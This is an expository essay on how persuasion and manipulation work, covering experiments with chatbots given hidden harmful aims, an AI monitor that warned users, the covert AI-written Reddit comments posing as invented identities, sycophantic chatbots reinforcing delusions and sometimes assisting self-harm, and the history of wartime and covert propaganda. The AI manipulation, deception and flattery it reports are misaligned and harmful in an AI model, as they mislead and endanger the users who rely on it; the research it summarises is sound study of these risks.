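Online investment fraud often follows a slower version of the same sequence. A stranger spends weeks befriending the victim, then suggests a small investment that appears to do well. The victim may even be able to withdraw some money, which makes the investment seem real. The stranger then asks for larger payments, often with a deadline and a reason to keep them secret. Americans reported losing more than $6 billion to investment fraud in 2024.

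Such losses don't require a method that works on most people. In 2012 the computer scientist Cormac Herley asked why some fraudsters send emails so absurd that almost everyone deletes them. His answer was that an absurd email puts off sceptics, who would cost the fraudster time and never pay. Suppose each reply costs $20 of work and each victim pays $2,000:

| Email | Replies | Victims | Income | Cost | Profit |
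|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 10,000 | 100 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Absurd | 500 | 80 | $160,000 | $10,000 | $150,000 |

The absurd email is less persuasive but much more profitable, because the few people who answer it are the ones who will believe the rest of the story. If an AI could hold conversations for almost nothing, scammers could afford to answer sceptics too, so they might use the believable email and catch more victims.

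### Chatbots with hidden agendas

A chatbot usually can't isolate or exhaust its users, but it can hide its aim from people who come to it for advice. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested hidden aims on 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In some conversations it had a secret harmful aim, such as encouraging risky investments, and a list of tactics that included flattery, guilt and false urgency. In others it had a secret aim meant to benefit the user, or no secret aim.

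Giving a chatbot a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief. If 30 percent of people would have moved that way otherwise, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 46 percent. Beliefs changed by an average of nearly 16 points out of 100, but this average doesn't measure the effect of manipulation, because it counts movement in either direction and includes conversations with the neutral chatbot. The median change was close to zero.

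Participants gave their second rating immediately, and Shen and colleagues deliberately avoided high-stakes subjects. They repeated the experiment with only one other AI model, on 115 people. Some of the "harmful" beliefs are quite reasonable, for instance that AI tools can help people learn, so someone who moves towards them hasn't necessarily been misled.

Two later experiments tested whether warnings help people resist manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that had a harmful aim, and about half of them saw labels identifying its tactics and hidden motives. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people talked with an AI while making decisions such as whom to hire or which fund to buy. For half of them, a second AI monitored the conversation and privately warned them of possible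 manipulation.

| Experiment | Outcome | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Average move towards the hidden aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Decisions that matched the hidden aim | 65.4% | 30.4% |

The figures for people who got no warning probably overstate the chatbots' effect. Smith and colleagues steered people towards topics they had first rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. There was no honest chatbot for comparison. In the decision experiment, some people might have picked the weaker candidate or the worse fund without a chatbot's influence.

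The gap between the two columns is better evidence, and it suggests that people could resist manipulation once they knew what to look for. But Smith and colleagues took their labels from the manipulative AI's own plans, which nobody would have in real life, and an attempt to identify the tactics from the text alone worked badly. In the other experiment, the second AI saw only the conversation. It was a weaker model than the manipulator but still cut the manipulator's success by more than half, though it also made people somewhat too suspicious of honest advice. Fitting the manipulation to each person's personality made no reliable difference, as in most research on psychological targeting.

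It's also unclear how much manipulative tactics add to ordinary argument. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to separate the two with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group used an AI that had a hidden goal and was told to use tactics such as fear and guilt. A second group used an AI that had the same goal but was told only not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

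On public policy, the AI used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to and 8.8 percent when not, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Both did better than the cards. Telling the AI to manipulate helped on some measures when people chose between invented investment funds or invented food supplements. People knew nothing about these products beyond what the researchers told them, so they had little information to counter a scare or a false promise.

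People also differ greatly in how they respond to the same persuader. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue openly with 84 people and asked for their belief after each of its messages. Of these, 44 people changed their belief by an average of four points out of 100. The other 40 changed theirs by an average of 44 points, mostly early on, and then moved partway back. The statistical method always sorts people into groups, so there may not be two distinct types of people.

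### The Reddit experiment

Participants in those studies knew they were taking part in research, but between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how AI wrote 16 possible replies to each post and another AI picked the best. For some posts, an AI also guessed the author's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The table gives the share of comments that earned a delta:

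| Who wrote the comment | Share earning a delta |
|---|---|
| Human users | 3% |
| AI trained on successful past comments | 9% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
| AI with the author's personal details | 18% |

When the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in 2025, the moderators made it public and complained to the university. The forum's users had not consented, and its rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Some of the AI accounts had used false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm and that the test would have been impossible if users had known about it. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

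The false identities also weaken the result as evidence about AI arguments, because readers judge a speaker partly by experience, and the experience here was invented. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because it sets the best of 16 AI drafts against every direct reply people wrote, including careless ones. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped more than half because those posts later disappeared. A delta is a public acknowledgement from someone who has asked to hear the other side, and it may mark only a small change of view. Even among people who had invited disagreement, more than four in five AI comments didn't earn one.

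### Chatbots and delusions

The most serious reports about chatbots mostly involve no hidden agenda. They describe people who became convinced during long conversations that, for example, the chatbot was conscious or they had discovered faster-than-light travel. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has collected almost 300 cases, and reports have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). The press often calls this "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that this isn't an established diagnosis and that existing evidence can't show whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

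*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70 percent of their messages. They said that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance in 37.5 percent, and implied that they were conscious in 21.2 percent. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56 percent of those cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10 percent.

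Conversations lasted more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, though people who were already attached to a chatbot would probably have talked longer anyway. Many of the 19 users came from a support group, so the sample can't show how common such experiences are. Another analysis of chat logs, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), found that chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 percent of their messages, and users did so in 15.3 percent of theirs. A statistical model fitted the conversations better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user as well as the user's influence on the chatbot. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, but an illness worsening for other reasons could produce some of the same pattern.

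Flattery can mislead even someone who reasons well, as *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* argues with a mathematical model. A simpler calculation gives the idea. Suppose a user gives a theory a 5 percent chance of being true, and thinks a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. If it agrees five times and the user treats each time as separate evidence, the odds become

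(0.05 / 0.95) × 2⁵ = 1.68,

which is a probability of 63 percent. If the chatbot would have agreed with anything, its agreement was worth nothing and the probability should still be 5 percent. The mistake lies in what the user assumes about the source, much as when someone takes a hundred fake accounts for a hundred independent people.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) gives the best figures on how often doctors see psychosis linked to chatbot use. A search of the records of 215,712 people who had received mental-health care at an American medical centre found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use, or about one in 7,700. In 18 of them the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms. Only three appeared to have been healthy beforehand. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic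 episode, which suggests people are most at risk early in an illness.

The true number could be higher, because doctors may not ask about chatbots or write down the answer. It could also be lower, since people who are becoming psychotic may turn to a chatbot because of their symptoms. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which the causes are hard to separate. Drugs had set off a man's mania, and a chatbot then appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice.

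Developers may be able to reduce the danger. Most of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattery. Bergson and colleagues also cite research in which a newer OpenAI model was more likely to challenge delusions. But *DelusionEval* (2026), a test based on the transcripts of 18 users, found that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of these conversations.

A chatbot can take up time that a person might have spent with friends, though it can't stop them from seeing anyone. It is also always available to agree with them. In Asch's experiments, one ally was enough to help most people hold out against a group that was wrong. A flattering chatbot can be that ally for someone with a delusion, helping them hold out even when the group is right.

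### How far the software comparison holds

Nobody has demonstrated a message that changes the mind of everyone who receives it. Manipulation succeeded most often on questions where people had little information, such as whether they had touched a key or which unfamiliar fund to buy. Getting people to act against their strong interests usually took hours of interrogation or months of contact, and many still refused. Warnings also undid much of manipulative chatbots' influence, which is hard to explain if those chatbots had bypassed people's judgement.

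This doesn't prove that no message can bypass a person's judgement. Ethical experiments can't test extreme manipulation, and no human researcher could search for such a message as widely as an advanced AI might. But a sender with a large enough audience can do great harm without bypassing anyone's judgement.

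## Psychological warfare against enemy soldiers and civilians

Armies have dropped billions of leaflets on each other since 1914, although soldiers have good reason to distrust enemy messages and their own officers may punish them for reading any. To find out whether the leaflets worked, armies questioned thousands of prisoners, and those interviews are still the main evidence on how persuasion works in war.

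### From the First World War to Linebarger's manual

Psychological warfare is ancient. *Minds Then Hearts* (Jacobson, 2005), a history of American psychological warfare in Korea, gives the example of the Athenian commander Themistocles, who left messages asking Persia's Ionian Greek allies to change sides. He put the messages where the Persians would see them too, so that even if the Ionians stayed loyal, the Persians might stop trusting them.

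Armies began to use psychological warfare systematically in the First World War. In 1918 Britain put Lord Northcliffe, a newspaper owner, in charge of propaganda to enemy countries. Balloons carried leaflets from his department, based at Crewe House in London, over the German lines, about 1.7 million in June and more than five million in October. A smaller American army unit dropped leaflets listing the rations that German prisoners would get. J. F. C. Fuller, a British officer, seems to have been the first to use the term "psychological warfare", in a 1920 book about tanks.

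The political scientist Harold Lasswell published the first major academic study of wartime propaganda, *Propaganda Technique in the World War*, in 1927. He identified four aims of such propaganda, which were to make the public hate the enemy, keep allies friendly, win over neutral countries and demoralise the enemy. He considered propaganda one of the most powerful instruments in the modern world, although he thought its effect depended on how tense the audience already was. Reliable opinion polls didn't yet exist, and his book describes what governments said and how they spread it without measuring whether anyone believed them.

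Paul Linebarger worked in American psychological warfare during the Second World War and turned its lessons into a 1948 manual, *Psychological Warfare*. He limited the term to propaganda against an enemy and the military measures that support it. He advised readers to analyse a piece of propaganda by identifying its source, timing, audience, subject and mission (what the sender wanted the audience to do). Linebarger was enthusiastic about psychological warfare, but in the 1954 edition, quoted by Jacobson, he warned that its effects "may be measured only in retrospect", and only if the analyst can separate them from the effects of the fighting.

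### The belief that propaganda had broken Germany

After 1918 many people believed that Allied propaganda had destroyed Germany's will to fight. Erich Ludendorff, the general who had directed much of the German war effort, wrote that it had hypnotised Germans as a snake does a rabbit. This claim suited Ludendorff because it shifted blame for the defeat away from Germany's generals. The claim also supported the legend that socialists and Jews had stabbed an undefeated army in the back. Adolf Hitler praised British propaganda at length in *Mein Kampf* and argued that Germany should learn from it.

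The British propagandists also benefited. *Secrets of Crewe House* (1920), by Northcliffe's deputy Campbell Stuart, cited German complaints about the leaflets as proof that they had worked. Allied soldiers had less reason to welcome this account, since it gave the leaflets some of the credit for their victory.

Historians now mostly attribute Germany's collapse in 1918 to military defeat and exhaustion. Germany lost hundreds of thousands of men it couldn't replace in its spring offensives, while American troops arrived in large numbers and the Allied blockade kept German civilians hungry. The Allies attacked repeatedly from July and had taken more than 350,000 prisoners by November. The historian Alexander Watson argues that worn-out junior officers often led their men into captivity.

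The timing also counts against propaganda as the main cause. At the end of September, before the month in which Crewe House sent the most leaflets, Ludendorff told his government to seek an armistice. The leaflets may still have persuaded some soldiers that captivity was safe, but their number grew as Germany's military position worsened, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the worsening position.

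### Open, disguised and unattributed propaganda

Practitioners call propaganda "white" if the sender admits responsibility for it, "black" if the sender poses as somebody else, and "gray" if the source is not named. The BBC's wartime broadcasts in German were white. The British also ran a black station, Soldatensender Calais, which they presented as a German forces' radio station. It mixed music and accurate news with stories meant to damage morale.

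A false source can help a sender avoid the listener's distrust of the enemy. It also lets the sender raise subjects that soldiers resent hearing about from the other side. *Some Psychological Lessons from Leaflet Propaganda in World War II* (Herz, 1949) describes German leaflets that showed British soldiers at Anzio, in Italy, pictures of Americans undressing British women. British officers there said the leaflets brought the British and American armies closer together.

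Herz had been chief leaflet writer at the Allied headquarters in Western Europe, and he was no more impressed by his own side's disguised propaganda. One gray leaflet showed a foreign labourer with a naked German woman. No secret press in Germany could have printed it in four colours, so German soldiers could easily tell that the Allies had made it. Herz thought such leaflets damaged the reputation for honesty that the open ones were trying to build. He also mentions a forged order telling German officers to save themselves in hopeless situations, which several American intelligence officers believed was real.

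Disguise can work better when the content is mostly news. Hosmer reports in *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars* that the American military disguised its "Voice of the Gulf" as a local Arab radio station during the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi prisoners rated it the most believable station after the BBC and Radio Monte Carlo.

Leaflets, radio and loudspeakers have different uses. A soldier can hide a leaflet and use it later as a pass. Radio can bring fresh news every day, but only to people with a set, and Korea had about one for every hundred people. With a loudspeaker, an army can tell a particular unit what to do at the moment it is ready to give up. In May 1951, after heavy shelling, the Americans dropped leaflets from a plane on 1,800 Chinese soldiers and told them through a loudspeaker that they could choose life or death. The broadcast then directed the soldiers to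 the United Nations lines, where they surrendered.

### Why German soldiers kept fighting

*Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948) is the best-known explanation of why German soldiers held out for so long against such appeals. Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, sociologists who had worked in Allied psychological warfare, based it mainly on interviews with prisoners. They concluded that Nazi convictions sustained the army's resistance "only to a very slight extent" (quoted in Library of Social Science, *Great Authors on World War II*, 2016). The soldier's small unit mattered more, because it gave him companionship and the respect of people he knew.

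According to the passage that Hosmer quotes, a hopeless tactical position, devastating bombardment or a lack of food and medical care weakened those ties, but a leaflet attacking Hitler did nothing to them. When interrogators asked prisoners which leaflets they remembered, most mentioned the promise of good treatment, and fewer than one in ten mentioned attacks on German leaders.

The historian Omer Bartov later objected that on the Eastern Front, where most German soldiers fought, casualties were so heavy that small groups of friends couldn't have held the army together. He gave more weight to Nazi indoctrination and harsh discipline. German military courts had perhaps 15,000 or more German soldiers executed, compared with 48 in the First World War. Shils and Janowitz also relied on what prisoners told the Western Allies, and captured soldiers had reason to play down their enthusiasm for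 Nazism.

Loyalty to a small unit doesn't always keep soldiers fighting. In the Gulf War, Iraqi officers and men often agreed that the war was pointless, and whole platoons and even battalions surrendered together. Close ties seem to make soldiers act as a group, and whether the group fights or surrenders depends on what its members think of their situation.

### How a surrender leaflet works

According to Herz, the two most successful leaflets of the campaign in Western Europe avoided politics. One was a safe-conduct pass, which told Allied soldiers to treat the bearer well. The other credited the German soldier with courage but pointed out that his side had too few tanks, planes and guns and had lost the war. It left him to decide whether to surrender. The back explained that to do so he should put down his weapon, helmet and belt, raise his arms, and wave a handkerchief or the leaflet.

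Such a leaflet is most useful to a soldier who is already thinking of giving up but is afraid to try. Suppose he believes there is a 20 percent chance that someone will shoot him on the way across and, if he gets there, a 25 percent chance that the enemy will kill him. He then puts his risk of dying at

1 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.40

The instructions might lower his estimate of the first risk to 15 percent, and the promise of good treatment might lower the second to 5 percent:

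1 − 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.19

The leaflet changes the soldier's decision only if he thinks his chance of dying where he is is between 19 and 40 percent. Below that range he will stay even if he reads the leaflet, and above it he will try to surrender without it. Bombing and hunger can bring many soldiers into that range at once. But if the soldier hears that the enemy shoots prisoners, the leaflet's promise loses most of its effect. He may also stay because he doesn't want to abandon his friends or because his government might punish his family.

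The promise has to be believable as well as true. Herz's team received a shipment of leaflets with genuine photographs of prison camps in North America, which showed an orchestra, billiards and comfortable chairs. German prisoners in Italy didn't believe them, and laughed at the idea that prisoners got eggs for breakfast. The team threw the shipment away. Later leaflets worked better with a less impressive promise, that being a prisoner was no fun but was better than being dead.

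Prisoners' comments also improved the safe-conduct pass. By its sixth printing the German text came before the English, with a note that the two were the same. The writers had added General Eisenhower's signature, then printed his name as well because Germans couldn't read his handwriting. They changed the colour from green to red so soldiers could spot it on the ground. They also made it valid for "one or several bearers", which would have helped a soldier who didn't want to leave his friends behind.

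### The trouble with asking prisoners

Herz judged leaflets by how many prisoners carried them, what prisoners remembered, and what they said about their surrender and the talk in their units. He also looked at captured documents and at whether German propagandists answered or copied a leaflet. These methods were good for detecting an illegible signature but much worse for estimating how many soldiers a leaflet had caused to surrender, because interrogators couldn't question those who had read it and fought on.

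Suppose leaflets reach 8,000 of the 10,000 soldiers holding a front, and 2 percent of the soldiers surrender whether or not they saw one. That gives 160 prisoners who saw the leaflets and 40 who did not. Interrogators will find that 80 percent of the prisoners had seen the leaflets, even though the leaflets had no effect on how many surrendered.

Asking prisoners why they surrendered isn't a reliable way to measure the effect of leaflets, because their answers depend on how the question is asked. Jacobson describes a study of 438 North Korean prisoners in the autumn of 1950. About 10 percent said they had surrendered because of leaflets when they answered in their own words, but 55 percent chose leaflets when researchers gave them a list of reasons. The list, as Jacobson gives it, didn't include hunger or air attack, although those were the two most common explanations for low morale in a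 separate analysis of 825 North Korean prisoners. The researchers thought leaflets might have caused about 30 percent of surrenders, or perhaps only 10 percent.

A survey of 1,006 prisoners the following winter allowed a better comparison. About 44 percent of those who had seen leaflets had surrendered voluntarily, compared with about 29 percent of those who hadn't. The leaflets may have caused some of that difference, but soldiers who were already thinking of surrender were probably also more likely to pick them up.

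The people reporting the results also had a stake in them. General Robert McClure, the American army's chief of psychological warfare, told senior officers early in the war that the army's programmes had influenced about two-thirds of enemy troops. He later said publicly that they had influenced about a third of prisoners.

Prisoner surveys can also miss real effects. A leaflet might make a soldier fire less often, distrust his officers, or desert and go home, and none of these would bring him to an interrogator. Jacobson points out that commanders who spend time stopping their men from reading leaflets have less time to prepare for battle. Communist officers in Korea warned that the leaflets carried germs.

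### Surrender in the Pacific

Japanese soldiers were especially hard to persuade. Their army taught them that surrender was a disgrace, and many expected the enemy to kill them if they gave up. This fear had some basis, as American troops routinely killed prisoners, according to *Paper Bullets* (Porter, 2010). American leaflet writers tried to make surrender less shameful by replacing "I surrender" with "I cease resistance", but they couldn't make American infantry keep the promise to spare prisoners.

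British psychological warfare officers in Burma concluded that leaflets had impressed only a tiny share of Japanese troops, while their American counterparts claimed to have weakened Japanese fanaticism. Porter concludes that nobody can fully settle how effective the campaign was.

The battle of Okinawa in 1945 suggests how much the success of surrender leaflets depended on the military situation. For the first 70 days, American forces took an average of fewer than four prisoners a day, despite dropping millions of leaflets. On 20 June, when the Japanese defence had collapsed, they took nearly 1,000. By the end of the month they had more than 7,000, including many local conscripts, and around 100,000 of the island's defenders were dead.

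### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

Hosmer compared three later wars for RAND, an American research institute. The table gives his estimates:

| War | Leaflets dropped in about seven weeks | Enemy soldiers captured, surrendered or defected | Enemy soldiers killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | 90 million | 171,000 | 450,000 |
| Vietnam, 1963–72 | 670 million | 161,000 | 851,000 |
| Gulf, 1991 | 29 million | 85,000 | 10,000 |

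The Gulf War had by far the fewest leaflets but the most surrenders relative to its length and deaths. Perhaps 160,000 of the at most 400,000 Iraqi soldiers in the area deserted before the ground offensive, in addition to the 85,000 who surrendered.

In the Korean War, the timing of surrenders is better evidence of what leaflets achieved than the total number. UN forces took about 90 percent of their North Korean prisoners between August and December 1950, when the North Korean army collapsed. They took 73 percent of their Chinese prisoners between April and June 1951, when a Chinese offensive failed and the UN counterattacked. They dropped most of their two billion leaflets in the second half of the war, when hardly anyone surrendered. Those leaflets may still have been convincing, but by then the two sides faced each other from fixed positions, and a soldier who wanted to surrender had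 little chance of getting across.

In Vietnam the main effort was the Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme, which offered communist fighters forgiveness, job training, cash for weapons and sometimes a house and land if they changed sides. About 122,000 Viet Cong, the communist fighters in the south, accepted. Most came from village militias and other low-level units. Of the 183,000 soldiers and civilians who had defected by May 1971, fewer than one in 100 held a middle or high rank. Defectors usually gave personal reasons, such as hardship, fear of death, homesickness or their families' need for money.

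These figures overstate what persuasion achieved. Much of what the programme offered was material, so its results don't show the effect of information alone. Payments for bringing in defectors also encouraged officials and middlemen to invent some. North Vietnamese regular soldiers, who were far from home and mostly believed in their cause, almost never accepted the offer. Only about 1,200 had defected by mid-1971, while perhaps 420,000 died in the war.

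The Gulf War produced the most favourable survey results. After the war, interviewers asked about 250 Iraqi prisoners about each type of message:

| Type of message | Had encountered it | Believed it | Said it influenced their surrender or desertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets | 98% | 88% | 70% |
| Radio | 58% | 46% | 34% |
| Loudspeakers | 34% | 18% | 16% |

Among the prisoners who had encountered each medium, about 71 percent said leaflets had influenced them, compared with 59 percent for radio and 47 percent for loudspeakers. Leaflets also reached more people than loudspeakers did, which explains much of why they look more than four times as influential overall.

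Iraqi soldiers were unusually well placed to check the leaflets against events. American planes dropped leaflets warning six divisions that B-52s would bomb them the next day, and the B-52s did. More leaflets then reminded the survivors that the first warning had been true and told them to expect another attack. As the messages had said, the bombing mostly hit tanks and guns, so soldiers could protect themselves by staying away from their equipment.

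These results still come only from soldiers who had been captured or had given up, and mostly from front-line infantry, who received the most leaflets. Many had been unwilling to fight for Kuwait before the bombing began, and some had hidden white flags to surrender with. The desertions are also awkward evidence for the campaign, because the leaflets that gave a destination directed soldiers to Saudi Arabia, and only a few thousand crossed before the ground war. Most deserters went home instead, partly because Iraq punished the families of men who crossed the lines.

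Hosmer concludes that mass surrenders followed when an army suffered sustained attack, ran short of food and then faced a ground offensive before it could recover. Neither the number nor the quality of the leaflets explained the difference between the wars. His comparison covers only five periods of fighting, which differed in many other ways, and much of it relies on the same kind of prisoner interviews. The US Air Force also paid for the study, and Hosmer gives air attacks much of the credit for the surrenders. But the timing of surrenders in Korea supports his conclusion, and that evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory or motives.

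Leaflets can be worthwhile even if they cause few of the surrenders. The Gulf campaign cost about $16.1 million. If it caused only one in 100 of the 85,000 surrenders, it cost about $19,000 for each soldier it persuaded to give up without a fight.

### Changed convictions, estimates of danger and deception

A soldier can surrender without changing his mind about the war. In Allied surveys, around 60 percent of German prisoners said they trusted Hitler as late as January 1945. Herz thought convincing such people that Nazism was evil might have taken months or years longer than convincing them that Germany was losing. They could see the evidence of defeat around them, and accepting it didn't require them to condemn their own side.

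Surrender leaflets show that people will accept information from an enemy when it matches what they can see and helps them survive. They provide little evidence that an enemy can change people's loyalties or moral views. Many of the best results came from soldiers whose commitment was already weak, such as the Iraqis in Kuwait and the village militias in Vietnam.

Military deception, by contrast, is usually meant to give a few commanders a false picture of where an army is or what it will do, and it doesn't need them to trust the sender. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used double agents, dummy equipment and fake radio traffic to suggest that their main attack would come near Calais. German commanders kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings. They had compared several sources, but the Allies controlled most of them, so the agreement between them was weak evidence.

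A leaflet writer wants soldiers to believe later leaflets too, whereas a deceiver may need to be believed only once. After the Anzio landing in January 1944, Allied leaflets predicted a battle of encirclement that did not happen. This was an honest mistake, but Herz thought such errors did lasting damage because telling the truth later doesn't necessarily restore trust.

An appeal to surrender or defect may be useful even if no one accepts it. Late in the Gulf War, American aircraft broadcast a radio frequency on which Iraqi commanders could call to surrender. The main purpose was to make Iraqi officers worry that the enemy was listening to their communications, and there is no record that anyone surrendered through it. In 1953 the UN command in Korea offered $50,000 to any communist pilot who delivered a MiG fighter, with an extra $50,000 for the first. Hosmer reports that the offer produced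 no defections. But it seems to have led the Soviet Union to withdraw its pilots, whose presence in the war was secret, in case one of them accepted.

### Why civilians were harder to move to action

Enemy civilians usually had fewer choices than soldiers. They couldn't surrender individually, and a dictatorship could imprison or kill them for protesting. Herz reports that towards the end of the Second World War, German civilians often responded to Allied propaganda by saying, "I agree with everything you say, but what am I to do?" In McGuire's chain, they had accepted the message but couldn't act on it.

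Herz found little evidence that the enormous number of leaflets dropped on Germany had any effect, except perhaps to build a reputation for honesty. He thought threats made helpless people bitter, and that demands they couldn't meet were no better. Early Soviet leaflets had made that mistake by telling German soldiers to overthrow Hitler. Propaganda worked better when it asked for something people could do in their own interest. In early 1945 the Allies named parts of Germany as danger areas to get large numbers of civilians moving, and Herz counts this among the few threats to civilians that worked as intended.

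Bombing was also meant to turn civilians against their governments. Hosmer found that air attacks on cities and other strategic targets rarely did this, and didn't force governments to give in unless their armies were also facing defeat or stalemate. In 1991 some Coalition planners hoped that Iraqis would overthrow Saddam Hussein, and one leaflet urged them to demonstrate against him, but there was no popular uprising during the bombing. Shia and Kurdish Iraqis rebelled after their army's defeat, but the United States declined to help them, and Saddam's forces crushed the revolts.

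## Covert influence on foreign publics

Governments also try to sway foreign publics in peacetime. They often use covert influence operations, which hide the source of a message, as disguised propaganda did in the Second World War. The KGB, the Soviet Union's intelligence service, called these operations "active measures", a term that also covered forgery and other secret political interference.

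Operators usually start with a fear or grievance that people already have. They plant a story that fits it in an outlet that does little checking, and conceal where the story came from. Then they try to get someone the audience trusts, such as a journalist, scientist or politician, to repeat it. Even a vigilant reader is then judging the motives of the person repeating the story, such as a professor who sincerely believes it, rather than those of the operators who planted it.

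### The Soviet story about AIDS

The historian Thomas Boghardt dates the start of the best-known Soviet campaign to 17 July 1983, according to the history website Bunk. That day the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper, published an anonymous letter from an "American scientist" who claimed that the United States had created AIDS as a weapon at Fort Detrick, an army base in Maryland. A KGB defector later said the agency had helped found the paper. The claim seemed somewhat plausible because Fort Detrick had housed the American biological-weapons programme until 1969.

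The letter added that the research would soon move to Pakistan, India's rival. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) recounts that the letter was meant to turn Indians against the United States, but that the story had little effect and the KGB left it alone for two years.

By 1985 AIDS was frightening people around the world, and the KGB tried again. On 7 September it told Bulgarian intelligence that it was working to persuade people abroad that the disease had come from secret American weapons experiments. In October the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published the accusation and cited the *Patriot*, so a Soviet paper appeared to be quoting an independent Indian one. According to *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (Bailey, 1987), the weekly also claimed that American servicemen who had been used as guinea pigs were spreading the virus.

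The story gained an expert advocate in Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, who argued in technical detail that scientists at Fort Detrick had made the virus by combining two others. Copies of his argument reached delegates at a 1986 summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe, and that October a British Sunday newspaper put his claims on its front page. The Soviet press agency Novosti and allied intelligence services also helped spread the story, according to the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*. It isn't clear how much Segal knew about intelligence services' part in promoting his claims.

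Bailey, a State Department official, wrote in April 1987 that the KGB's AIDS story had appeared in major newspapers in more than 50 countries. The historian Douglas Selvage considers the campaign remarkably effective, according to History News Network's *Lessons From Operation 'Denver,' the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*. That description fits how widely the story spread, but newspaper coverage doesn't show how many readers believed it.

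Some people did come to believe something similar. In a 1992 survey, about 15 percent of Americans thought it was definitely or probably true that the AIDS virus was deliberately created in a government laboratory. In a survey of 500 Black Americans published in 2005, more than a quarter thought the virus came from a government laboratory.

We can't tell from these surveys how many people the KGB persuaded, because there is no comparable group of Americans whom the campaign never reached. Black Americans also had their own reason to be suspicious. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated so that it could observe the disease. Some Americans already suspected their government of creating AIDS before the Soviet campaign reached them, so the rumour might have spread widely without the KGB.

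The campaign also led American officials to threaten to stop cooperating on AIDS research just as the Soviet Union was beginning to need the help, and in late 1987 leading Soviet scientists publicly disowned the story. Soviet media mostly dropped it, but people elsewhere went on repeating it. In 1992 the head of Russian foreign intelligence, Yevgeny Primakov, acknowledged the KGB's role.

### The Internet Research Agency

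Social media let operators pose as ordinary citizens and reach the public without a friendly newspaper. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg financed by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran thousands of accounts in the names of invented Americans and American groups. Some posed as Black activists and others as Texan nationalists or Christian conservatives. In May 2016 two of its Facebook pages organised opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and a few dozen people attended. One page posed as anti-Muslim Texans and the other as American Muslims.

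Facebook told Congress that the agency's posts might have reached 126 million Americans over about two years. It also said these posts made up roughly one in every 23,000 posts in people's feeds. Both figures can be right because the 126 million includes anyone who saw even one of the agency's posts.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues tested whether the Russian posts changed anyone's mind. They used survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users who had also let them study their accounts. The same people answered questions in April and October 2016 and again after the election, according to a New York University summary, *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race* (2023). The researchers worked out which Russian posts could have appeared in each person's feed, then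 checked whether people who could have seen more of them had changed their views more.

Trinity College Dublin's *Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during 2016 US election* found that 1 percent of the Twitter users studied accounted for 70 percent of exposures to Russian posts, and that strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user had about four Russian posts a day in their feed, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians. If exposure was as concentrated in that month as over the whole campaign, the top 1 percent averaged about 280 Russian posts a day and everyone else about 1.2.

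Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or voting. An earlier study by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, published in 2020, followed 1,239 Twitter users for about a month in late 2017 and also detected no change among those who had interacted with the agency's accounts.

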